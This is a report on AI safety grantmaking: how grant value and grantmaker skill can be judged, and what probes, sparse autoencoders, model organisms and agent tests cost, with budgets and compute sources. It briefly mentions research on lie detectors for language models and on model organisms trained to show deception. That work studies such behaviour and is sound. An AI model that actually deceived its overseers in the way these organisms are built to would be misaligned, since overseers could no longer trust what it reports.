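The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Manifund called 20% conservative, since roughly half of Resolution's founding team seemed to come from Timaeus. It also assumed that Timaeus sold the same share of its imaginary equity every year, but did not reduce the first donors' stake as later donors bought in. Selling 20% in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would cut that stake to 51% of its original size (0.8³). Only $108m of the grant is guaranteed, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, and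 the other $52m depends on hiring and computing needs.

| Assumption changed | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Manifund's version) | 53 | $7.6m |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | 133 | $19.1m |
| Timaeus gets 5% of the credit | 13 | $1.9m |
| Only the guaranteed $108m counts | 36 | $5.15m |
| Later donors dilute the first ones | 27 | $3.9m |

A more basic problem is that the $160m is money for Resolution to spend, not the value of its research. Investors pay more for a company when they expect larger profits, but a grant is a cost. If Timaeus had found a way to do the same work for a tenth of the money and so raised less, Manifund's method would have given the first grant a lower value. The figure also reflects one donor's opinion, because Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder.

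In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, written for Manifund, Richardson (2025) said that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding without Manifund's regrantors, but credited them with helping it start several months sooner. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, thought the regrantors' public support had also helped persuade other funders. Because the early grant may have caused some of the later fundraising, that fundraising is a poor independent check on whether the regrantors judged the research correctly.

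Manifund also picked this case after it had succeeded, and suggested that it might be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. The Timaeus grant cannot prove the value of Manifund's program, although Manifund (2026) argued in a later appeal for donations that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program." The appeal does include evidence that other researchers use the tools it funded, which is a more direct sign of research value than a further grant. Manifund gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who released a widely used software library for sparse autoencoders, and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, whose interpretability tools Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used.

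### How long a record would have to be

Manifund's argument depends on hits-based giving, the view that a few large successes can justify many failures. The ARM Fund shares this view. The approach is reasonable, but it makes good funders hard to recognise.

Suppose a $50,000 grant has a 5% chance of producing something worth $2m and otherwise produces nothing. On average it is worth $100,000, twice its cost. A funder that makes 20 such grants spends $1m and can expect one success on average, whose value has to cover the cost of all 20. But the funder has a 36% chance of getting no successes (0.95²⁰).

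A less skilful funder, whose grants succeed only 2.5% of the time, would just break even on average. It would still have a 40% chance of at least one success in 20 grants, and a success would give it an impressive story to tell donors. An observer would need to follow about 310 of a funder's grants to tell whether its success rate is 5% or 2.5%. That sample size would leave a 5% chance of mistaking the weaker funder for the better one and a 20% chance of failing to recognise the better one. At 20 grants a year, it would take more than 15 years to reach.

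The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, which would be easily enough for this test if somebody had recorded the outcomes consistently. Manifund's 331 regrants would also be enough to judge the programme as a whole, but not its individual regrantors, who average about 15 grants each. If all 22 regrantors were at the break-even level and made 15 grants each, about seven would still have at least one success by luck. Manifund plans to give more money to regrantors who make exciting grants, so it may reward some of them for luck.

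Outsiders also can't see some of the evidence. Hazell wrote that many of Coefficient Giving's most impressive successes were too sensitive to describe and advised prospective grantmakers to ask about them privately. This may be true, but donors can't weigh successes they don't know about, and they would also need to know about the failures.

### Should researchers or professional grantmakers judge?

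In 2025, the former head of an AI policy group that several funders had turned down looked up the careers of staff at five AI safety funders. None seemed to have made grants at a philanthropy outside the effective altruism movement. The former head argued that the staff had therefore invented their own methods or learned them from one another. AI safety rarely provides the clear results that might have corrected any mistakes in those methods.

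As a remedy, the critic proposed that independent judges use a written scoring sheet with a fixed number of points for each criterion. The critic had used such sheets to award grants for homelessness services, and a project could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, asked managers to give each application a single score from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average score passed a threshold. One of its managers replied that no functional fund used formal criteria.

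Some AI safety funders prefer grant evaluators who know the research. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) recruited two managers with research backgrounds, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, to assess AI safety proposals more carefully, and gave each a trial round first. Manifund argues that part-time experts notice opportunities in their own networks that a professional grantmaker would miss, and that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000.

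NIH reviewers are working scientists who score proposals against written criteria, and they still disagree. In Norway, reviewers whom funders chose for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than other panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues expected clearer criteria and more structured reviews to help only a little. This is evidence about agreement rather than accuracy, since an expert who disagrees with everyone else may be right.

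The critic's remedy would therefore probably not make the choices much more consistent, though applicants would know what the funder wanted and the funder could later check which criteria had predicted good research. But advances in interpretability are much harder to count than apartments, and a scoring sheet that awarded points for papers or citations would encourage researchers to pursue more papers and citations.

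### When evaluators know the applicants

Researchers who judge grants in their own field often know the applicants. Of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus, Evan Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS and Ryan Kidd runs MATS. Richardson described Hubinger's knowledge as exactly what regranting is meant to use. A mentor who has watched someone work for months knows far more about them than a stranger reading a proposal. But mentors may overrate their own students, and they gain some credit if those students succeed.

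If four regrantors trust the same people, their judgments are not independent. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that very high agreement among reviewers can mean they are too alike to notice what the others have missed.

Excluding everyone with a connection to an applicant would make many grants harder to judge. Even Sempere, an outside reviewer of the Long-Term Future Fund, left out five of the 28 grants (18%), worth $195,000 in total, because of perceived conflicts of interest. A funder could instead let an applicant's mentor describe the applicant's work in writing and ask someone else to decide.

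A funder could also record which applicants its mentors know and compare the results later. If a mentor's private knowledge is valuable, grants to acquaintances should do better than grants to strangers with similar scores. If they do worse, favouritism is a more likely explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because a well-connected mentor may keep helping the project after the grant.

### A cheap test

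A funder could begin by asking a second evaluator to score every application without seeing the first evaluator's scores. At 15 minutes each, 100 applications would take 25 hours and cost $2,500 at $100 an hour, and the funder would have the result within weeks. If the two evaluators' scores were almost unrelated, the funder would know not to rely on small differences in score between applications.

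To find out whether the scores predict good work, the funder would have to keep them and have the projects graded later. After two years, it could pay an outside researcher $4,000 to spend an hour grading each of 40 funded projects without seeing the original scores. The grader should read any papers or code and ask the grantees about unpublished work, since Sempere's searches missed some of it. Forty projects would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.45 or more. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.09, and detecting one that weak would require roughly 1,000 projects, so small funders would have to combine their results.

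The whole test would cost $6,500, or 0.65% of a $1m round. For almost no extra money, the funder could also award some grants by lottery among the projects reviewers considered good enough. It could then compare the winners with the losers to see what the money achieved, and with the projects reviewers ranked highest to see whether the ranking helped. In the 2026 grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed far more projects than they could fund, so the organisers could have held such a lottery without funding anything the reviewers rejected.

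## What computing a small project uses and costs

The lie detector team's $132,000 budget includes $15,000 for computing and model access. An evaluator can check a figure like this by multiplying a few numbers, because the cost of most AI experiments depends mainly on the size of the model, the amount of text and the price of the machine.

A team without its own machines can rent graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one GPU. The examples below use Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists the standard version at $4.39 an hour. Nebius, a competitor, set its price at $4.50 from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Runpod also offers slower versions of the H100 from $2.89, and the older A100 for about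 $2.10 to $2.20.

### Will the model fit?

A model normally has to fit in GPU memory to run. Its size is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the bytes each one takes up. Two bytes is usual, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB and a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB. The smaller model fits on one H100 with plenty of room for activations, while the larger one needs at least two. Storing each parameter in half a byte would shrink the larger model to 35 GB, but such coarse rounding also changes the activations, which is a drawback if the team wants to study them.

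Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two bytes hold the parameter and two hold its gradient, which the training program uses to update it. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients. The 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 128 GB, and the 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 GB, which would fill 14 H100s and leave no room for activations.

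Low-rank fine-tuning, often called LoRA, needs far less memory than full fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each large one. A square matrix 4,096 numbers wide has 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, its pair has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many, and only these need 16 bytes each. An 8-billion-parameter model then takes about 17 GB plus activations, so a 48 GB card, which Runpod rents for $0.69 an hour, is usually enough.

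### How long will it take?

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens, two rules give the number of arithmetic operations:

- running a model takes about 2 × N × T
- training a model takes about 6 × N × T

When a model processes a token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is where the 2 comes from. Training also works backwards through the model to compute the gradients, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the token. Both rules leave out the work of comparing tokens with each other, so they underestimate the computation needed for very long texts.

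An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at this precision. A well-written program might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, which is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour. Dividing a project's total operations by that number gives the GPU-hours it needs.

These rules give the following costs for five kinds of project, the last with two model sizes. The GPU costs are based on Runpod's price of $4.39, and all the costs assume that everything works the first time.

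| Project | Amount of work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect activations for a probe, 8 billion parameters | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations | 0.04 | $0.20 |
| Train one sparse autoencoder | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations | 13 | $59 |
| Fine-tune one model organism, 8 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations | 1 | $4.39 |
| Test a frontier model on agent tasks, 500 attempts | 1.3 billion tokens | — | $1,245 |
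| Train from scratch, 1 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations | 83 | $366 |
| Train from scratch, 7 billion parameters | 5.9 × 10²¹ operations | 4,083 | $17,926 |

### Probing a model

Suppose the lie detector team has 20,000 true and false answers of 200 tokens each, or 4 million tokens. Running them through an 8-billion-parameter model to collect its activations takes 160 seconds of H100 time. Training the probe adds almost no time, because a simple probe has only about 4,000 parameters. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same answers, the comparison that Open Philanthropy's call asked for, would cost about 60 cents per pass through the data. Even collecting activations from a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than $2.

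The amount of data the team stores affects the cost more than the computation does. If the model has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 activations per token, storing the activations for the last token of every answer takes 5 GB. Storing them for every token takes about 1 TB, which costs roughly $50 a month at Runpod.

The computing will still cost far more than 20 cents, because the researchers need a GPU while they write code, look at results and fix mistakes. If each of them keeps an A100 on for six hours a day over 125 working days, the two cards cost $3,285. Cards with 48 GB would be enough for much of this work and would cost $1,035 for the same hours.

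### Training a sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder in this example splits the 4,096 activations that one layer produces for each token into 65,536 parts, called features, only a few of which are active at once. One matrix converts activations to features and another converts them back, giving 2 × 65,536 × 4,096, or about 537 million parameters. This size is realistic for current research; *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google's guide to its own autoencoders, generally recommends about 64,000 or 256,000 features.

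Training the autoencoder on a billion tokens takes 2.2 GPU-hours. The team first has to run the 8-billion-parameter model on all that text to get the activations, which takes another 11.1 GPU-hours. The team can shorten this step by stopping the model at the layer it wants to study. For a layer halfway through, this reduces the total from 13.3 GPU-hours to 7.8, and the cost from $59 to $34.

The team also has to decide whether to store the activations or regenerate them when needed. Activations for a billion tokens, at 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, take up 8.2 TB. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who trained hundreds of autoencoders at Google DeepMind for *Gemma Scope*, calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general.

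At Runpod's prices, storing this project's full set of activations would cost $410 a month, or about $137 for ten days, while generating them again would cost $49. A month of storage would save a small team money only if it would otherwise have to regenerate the full set at least nine times. The comparison may differ for Google, which probably pays much less for its own disks than Runpod charges.

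Stored activations also need a fast disk. The disk would have to supply about 1 GB a second to keep the H100 busy, close to the rate Lieberum and colleagues needed for a similar model. With a slower disk, the team would be paying for a GPU that is idle much of the time.

### Making a model organism

A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a fault, such as deception, so they can study it. Suppose a team makes one by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes over the data. Training on these 30 million tokens takes about one GPU-hour. Low-rank fine-tuning takes somewhat less because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights.

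Generating the conversations may cost more than the training. If a commercial model writes them from 500-token instructions, the team buys 5 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens at the batch rate, which is half price for requests that can wait. The data would cost $55, more than twelve times as much as the training run.

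One organism is rarely enough. The team would also need a control model trained on similar data without the fault, and several copies of each to see whether the behavior is consistent. For three faults, each with its own control, five copies of each model would make 30 models, which would cost $132 to train. The six sets of conversations, one for each fault and one for each control, would cost another $330. Training 30 models with 70 billion parameters on the same data would cost $1,152.

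Teams can do this only with models they are allowed to train. OpenAI notes in its price list, *Flagship models*, that fine-tuning is closed to new users. Existing users can still train GPT-4.1, an older model, for $25 per million tokens, so the 30 million tokens above would cost them $750. A new team has to use a model with open weights or another company's service.

### Testing a frontier model through its API

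A plain question-and-answer test is cheap. The lie detector team could also compare its probe with Claude Fable 5.2 by asking the model to judge all 20,000 answers. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, or half that in batches. At 300 input and 200 output tokens per answer, judging them all in one batch would cost $104.

Testing agents costs more. An agent works through a task in steps, for instance by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. At each step, the program sends the model the whole conversation so far. If an agent takes n steps and each adds t tokens, the program sends t × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens. With 50 steps of 2,000 tokens, that is 2.55 million tokens, although the final conversation is only about 100,000 tokens long.

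At the full input price, one such attempt would cost $21.40 with Fable 5.2, including $1 for 25,000 tokens of output. Caching reduces this to $2.49, because the company stores the part of the conversation that the model has already processed and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it. Adding new text to the cache costs $10 per million tokens.

A set of 100 tasks with five attempts each therefore costs $1,245 with caching and $10,700 without it. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same basic prices, but reusing a million cached tokens costs $0.40, so the same attempts would cost $1,490 with caching. Anthropic's smallest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, could make the 500 attempts for about $25. Researchers can use it to find bugs in the test before paying for a stronger model.

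Anthropic's cheaper caching option keeps a conversation for five minutes after its last use, so if an agent runs a program for ten minutes, its conversation has to be cached again. For a 100,000-token conversation, this costs $1 instead of 2 cents. The batch discount is little help with agents because each step depends on the previous one.

A bigger uncertainty is how much the model writes before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, measured Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings. At the highest setting, the model produced 11 times as many output tokens as at the lowest, and it scored 66 instead of 58. At the second-highest setting, it scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task, compared with $3.76 at the highest. In the 500-attempt example, multiplying the output by 11 would add at least $5,000.

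Models from different companies can also cost different amounts per task even when their token prices are the same. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra matched Fable's score on the firm's main index at about 40% of the cost per task. A team can estimate its project's cost by running perhaps ten tasks with each model and scaling up the bill.

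The smallest examples in a price list can mislead too. Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session costs $0.58, but it uses a cheaper model and only 50,000 input tokens. The Decoder reports that one run of an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $9,940 with Claude Fable 5, about two-thirds of the lie detector team's $15,000.

### Training from scratch

Some questions require training a new model, such as whether removing dangerous material from the training text also removes that knowledge from the model. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters would therefore need 20 billion tokens and 83 GPU-hours, or about ten hours on eight H100s.

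If the team follows this rule, the cost rises with the square of the model's size. A model seven times larger needs seven times as many tokens, so training it takes 49 times as much computation. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens would take the same eight H100s about three weeks. At Runpod's slightly higher price for linked machines, $4.79 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $19,559.

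The experiment above needs at least two models, one trained on the filtered text and one on the original. Training both would cost $732 at the smaller size and about $36,000 at the larger, not counting any runs repeated because of mistakes.

### Why real bills are several times higher

Researchers rarely know the best settings in advance, so they run a sweep, training several versions with different settings. The main Gemma Scope release covers more than 400 combinations of model, layer and autoencoder size. Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions of each, with more or fewer features active at once, so they released over 2,000 autoencoders in total.

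Training also starts from random numbers, so a result may be partly luck. Researchers check this by repeating the run with different random seeds, which set those numbers. Even Google has limited these repeats. Its follow-up release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), included them for only one combination of size and sparsity in each group of models that had any.

Suppose the small team wants twelve versions of its autoencoder, one for each combination of four sparsity settings and three seeds. Training them separately would cost $703. The team can instead train four at once on the same stream of activations, so the large model has to process the text only three times. This would ideally lower the cost to $264, but several things can raise it.

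| What happens | Total GPU-hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 60 | $264 |
| The code runs at half the assumed speed | 120 | $528 |
| A bug also ruins one group of four | 160 | $704 |
| Someone also leaves the GPU on for 40 idle hours | 200 | $880 |

The final bill is 3.3 times the ideal cost of the twelve autoencoders and 15 times the cost of training one. None of these problems is unusual. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% of their chips' theoretical speed with careful engineering, but a two-person team may not have time to tune its code. Storing the activations for a month would add $410.

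Prices can also change between the application and the experiment. H100 rental prices rose 35% from January 2026 to early autumn, and prices for the newer H200 rose 160%, according to figures from the investor Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes an earlier rise to AI companies spending newly raised money on GPUs and demand for AI coding tools and open models. When Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50, the increase added about $2,650 to the cost of the 7-billion-parameter training run.

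### Computing reported in published studies

A few published figures allow a rough check of the earlier estimate. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training one autoencoder on a language model took about 24 hours on an A100, which would cost about $50 at Runpod's current price. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's theoretical speed, so the autoencoder priced earlier in this section would take about 43 hours on an A100 and cost about $90. The two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, though a different model or amount of text would change either one. The paper's smallest experiments, on toy models, took about 30 minutes on a gaming GPU that now rents for 50 cents an hour.

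Researchers can also cut costs by training for less time. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares training methods on a model with 2.6 billion parameters. Its main runs used about 50 million tokens, and the experiments collected activations from up to 500 million. By the formula, running the whole model on all 500 million would take 1.8 H100-hours and cost about $8. Gemma Scope's autoencoders for the same model were each trained on at least 4 billion tokens, 80 times as many as the main runs used. A short run is often enough to compare two methods, but it may miss features that appear only with longer training.

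Using autoencoders that someone else has trained costs the least. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several released collections, including six autoencoders with 65,536 features each for an 8-billion-parameter model. Each test used 50,000 activations for setup and up to 100,000 more for the test itself. Running the model on 150,000 tokens takes about six seconds of H100 time.

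These figures are for individual experiments. They leave out abandoned ideas and failed runs, so they support the formulas but are of little use for estimating the cost of a whole project.

The best information on the computing available to researchers dates from April 2024, when *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting machines, so most relied on their institution's own. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so its sample may not be representative, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still cited it in November 2026.

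Four A100s could train the 1-billion-parameter model in under three days, but the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 137 days. Most of the projects priced here therefore fit on ordinary academic machines, though researchers who share them may have to wait. Between 70% and 80% of the respondents used their GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones. Only 17% trained language models of under a billion parameters from scratch.

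### Gemma Scope, beyond a small team's reach

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's set of autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open models and a few layers of a third. Lieberum and colleagues reported that it took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so 20% comes to about 6.3 × 10²² operations.

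Google DeepMind (2024) instead reported using about 15% of the computing that trained Gemma 2 9B. That model has 9 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, according to Google's *Model Page* (2024), so 15% comes to 6.5 × 10²² operations. The two figures agree closely, and either one amounts to roughly 45,000 H100-hours. At Runpod's price, that would cost nearly $200,000, more than the lie detector team's whole grant.

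This works out to about 22 GPU-hours for each of the more than 2,000 autoencoders, not far from the 13 in the example above. The total was high mainly because Google's researchers wanted to follow a computation from layer to layer, which required autoencoders throughout the model.

Storage would have been an even bigger obstacle for a small team. The project saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 million GB, which would cost $1.1m a month to store at Runpod. A small team could avoid most of this cost by regenerating activations when it needed them, but it would then pay for more GPU time.

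Gemma Scope 2 was larger still: Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for it and trained more than 1 trillion parameters in total. Some of its models cover several layers at once, and their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained versions spanning every layer only for Google's two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Their multi-layer versions for the larger models covered four layers.

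### A six-month budget for two researchers

The budget below breaks down the lie detector team's $15,000, assuming the researchers do most of their work on an 8-billion-parameter model and then repeat the main tests on a larger one.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | two people, $50,000 each | $100,000 |
| Everyday GPUs | two A100s, 750 hours each | $3,285 |
| Tests on a 70-billion-parameter model | four H100s for 100 hours | $1,756 |
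| Fine-tuned comparisons and training against the probe | 200 H100-hours | $878 |
| Storage | 2 TB for six months | $600 |
| Frontier-model comparisons | ten batches at $104 | $1,040 |
| AI research agents | 1,250 sessions at $2.49 | $3,113 |
| Margin for failed runs and price rises | about 40% of the computing items above | $4,328 |
| Checking the data labels | from the original proposal | $5,000 |
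| Fiscal sponsor's fee | 10% of the items above | $12,000 |
| Total | | $132,000 |

Salaries make up 76% of the total and computing 11%. Another 35% rise in GPU prices would add about $2,070, less than half the margin. If the team received only half its computing money, it could drop the tests on the larger model, use the 48 GB cards and cut back on agents. But the researchers would still need their salaries, so halving the whole grant would mean a shorter project or a single researcher.

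Other projects with the same $100,000 in salaries would have very different computing bills. The figures below exclude everyday GPUs and research agents. For GPU work, the figures are 3.3 times the ideal cost, as in the autoencoder example.

| Project | Computing | Largest cost in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve autoencoders at one layer | $880 | salaries |
| Twelve autoencoders at each of 32 layers | up to $28,000 | salaries |
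| Thirty model organisms, 8 billion parameters | $765, including $330 for data | salaries |
| Agent tests of five frontier models, four rounds each, low effort | $25,000 | salaries |
| The same agent tests, high effort | $125,000 | API access |
| Two models from scratch, 1 billion parameters | $2,400 | salaries |
| Two models from scratch, 7 billion parameters | $118,000 | GPUs |

The cost estimate for the agent tests is based on the assumptions that all five models cost as much as Fable 5.2 and that high effort multiplies the output by 11. Cheaper models would greatly reduce the bill. The estimate for the 32 layers is an upper limit, because one pass through the text can supply activations for several layers.

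The figures in the last row are less certain. A careful team would find its bugs and choose its settings on small models, so the large runs might cost only twice the ideal, or $72,000 in total. GPU time costs more than the salaries once it reaches about 2.8 times the ideal. An applicant proposing to train at this size should therefore show a successful small run and explain what the team will do if the first large one fails.

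### What AI research agents add

The budget allows each researcher five agent sessions per working day, each as long as the 50-step test above. The agents might write code, run experiments or analyse results. At $50,000 for 125 eight-hour days, a researcher's time costs $50 an hour, so a $2.49 session pays for itself if it saves three minutes. But checking the agent's work also takes time, and an unnoticed mistake could waste weeks.

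The bill rises quickly if one agent directs many others. *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model coordinating hundreds of subagents, and even more than a thousand, in Anthropic's own tests. If 1,000 subagents each used as many tokens as one 50-step session, a single job would cost $2,490.

Agents also increase the GPU bill, because they can start experiments faster than a person and continue overnight. Eight H100s cost $35 an hour, so an agent that kept them busy for a month would use about $25,600 of GPU time, even if its own tokens cost very little. A broken experiment left running on the same machines over a weekend would waste about $1,700. Before letting an agent rent machines, a team should set a spending limit and have the machines switch off automatically when a run fails.

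## Where small teams get computing and model access

The lie detector team's budget includes $15,000 in cash for computing and model access. Many teams get some of these resources in kind instead, as company credits, time on a shared cluster or national supercomputer, or remote use of a model somebody else runs. This can save a lot of money, but most programmes restrict who can apply and what they can run. Some also make researchers depend on the companies whose models they study.

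### How short of computing are researchers?

Nobody seems to have surveyed independent safety researchers about their computing, so the best evidence comes from AI research in general. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The accepted papers typically used four GPUs, but a few projects used far more, which raised the mean to 46. A typical respondent to the smaller survey in *$100K or 100 Days* could also use four GPUs.

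Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs were used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the number the author gave them. In 46% of these cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% the author had used fewer. Some authors had run experiments they left out of the final paper. A team that plans its budget from published figures will therefore tend to ask for too little.

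Academics often have to wait for GPUs. In the *$100K or 100 Days* survey, 66% of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. One described waits of two to three days, and another said the waits were much longer near deadlines. Of all respondents, 41% said their cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of model they can train. A professor at a liberal arts college had no cluster, only four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer.

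It is less clear that more computing would improve research. Hao and colleagues found that papers that used more computing power received more citations, but rich and famous institutions tend to have more of both. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers from leading language-processing conferences and reached the conclusion in its title. The more than 500 AI researchers surveyed for *Resource Democratization* were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about computing. The exceptions were people who already used a lot of computing and wanted more. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, published an earlier report on what appears to be the same survey and found few differences between academic and industry researchers.

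These results fit the budgets of small safety projects, where salaries usually cost far more than GPUs. Free computing matters most to teams that train large models or run many long agent tests, but it does little for a group that can't pay anyone to use it.

### Cash and credits

Cash is the most flexible kind of support. A team with cash can rent a GPU the same day from the cheapest provider and spend anything left over on something else. The main risks are that prices rise after the funder has fixed the grant, and that the money arrives after the bill. Like AISI's Challenge Fund, the Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. It may make one payment in advance, only in exceptional circumstances. BlueDot offered people on its technical project course small grants for GPU rental and API use, and told them to get in touch before spending anything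 they expected it to reimburse.

A team could also buy a machine. *$100K or 100 Days* put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000 in 2024, compared with about $650,000 to reserve a similar one from Amazon's cloud for five years. If all eight GPUs stay busy for those five years, owning works out at 57 cents per GPU-hour, before electricity and maintenance, and renting at $1.86. At Runpod's current price of about $2.15, $200,000 would rent 93,000 A100-hours, and the lie detector team plans to use 1,500. Buying makes sense for a university department with many users but not for a two-person project.

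Compute credits are prepaid use of a particular company's service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models with open weights. The company wants research on such models. Its suggested questions include whether developers can train a model to defend computer systems better without also making it better at attacking them, and whether they can build safeguards that survive further training by someone trying to remove them. Another is when training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. Other safety projects that could use the credits may also apply.

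The Alignment Project offers credits alongside cash. Its first round had up to £5m in Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that helped fund it. Split equally among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each, but AISI decides each project's mix of cash, credits and expert help separately. By August 2026, AISI was also offering API credits. *How to apply* lists independent teams as eligible, but other guidance for the call accepted only organisations, so a team without an organisation may want to check before writing a proposal.

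Cloud credits can bring extra paperwork. Stanford HAI's *Call for AWS Cloud Credit Proposals*, for example, requires a short report after six months and a final one after a year or when the credits run out. But with credits, a team doesn't have to pay for computing first and wait to be reimbursed, as it would with a grant paid in arrears.

### What $50,000 of each would buy

Suppose three funders each offer the lie detector team $50,000, the first in cash, the second in credits from a large cloud company, and the third in Tinker credits. The table shows how much of the team's planned spending each offer could cover. It leaves out the margin for failed runs, the data checks and the sponsor's fee.

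| Planned cost | Amount | Cash | Cloud credits | Tinker credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $100,000 | yes | no | no |
| GPUs and storage, except fine-tuning | $5,641 | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning | $878 | yes | yes | yes |
| Frontier models and research agents | $4,153 | yes | only models the company sells | no |
| Most that $50,000 could replace | | $50,000 | $10,672 | $878 |

The cash would pay one of the researchers for six months. The cloud credits would replace at most $10,672 of spending, and the Tinker credits less than $900. The $900 figure may be too high because part of the fine-tuning trains a model against the probe, which requires access to the model's activations, and a fine-tuning service may not provide it.

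The comparison is different for other projects. Training two 7-billion-parameter models from scratch would cost about $39,000 if nothing went wrong, so either cash or cloud credits could pay for one attempt. Tinker credits could not, because the service adapts existing models. A team fine-tuning hundreds of large model organisms, however, might use all $50,000 of Tinker credits and prefer not to manage the machines itself.

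A funder should therefore value credits at what the team would otherwise have spent, not at face value. Applicants should do the same when they report other support. If the lie detector team wrote that it had already raised $50,000, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it could pay a salary.

### Shared clusters and hubs

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, lets outside safety researchers use its cluster of 256 A100s for free. Renting that many from Runpod for a year would cost roughly $4.8m. The cluster has supported well-known work, including a lie detector very different from the one in this example. The detector's creators asked a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and judged from the answers whether it had lied.

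New users now have little chance of getting access to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster. In its form *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, which was closed by April 2025, CAIS had said that the cluster was primarily for professors because capacity was limited. CAIS later said that it was accepting new outside users only if they had a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety research, and Schmidt Sciences' 2026 awards are running late.

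Researchers who get access to the cluster still have to share it. Its scheduling program gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, and users may be unable to reserve any in the weeks before a conference deadline, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form*. Staff approve each project in advance and can suspend anyone who uses the machines for something else. This is reasonable for a free service, but a researcher who finds a more promising question partway through a project may need permission to pursue it.

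The Foresight Institute offers computing, office space and grants at its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Applicants to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* could ask for any combination of these. Individuals, companies and nonprofits were eligible, but Foresight strongly preferred people who would work at a hub in person, and considered requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. Moving to San Francisco to get a few thousand dollars' worth of GPU time would not make financial sense, so the hubs suit people who live nearby or especially want to work around other researchers.

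The 2026 call, which closed on 31 October, also favoured projects that use AI as their main tool. Its topics included computers that individuals or communities own, cooperation among AI agents, and AI-led work in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. An ordinary interpretability project would have been hard to fit under any of these topics.

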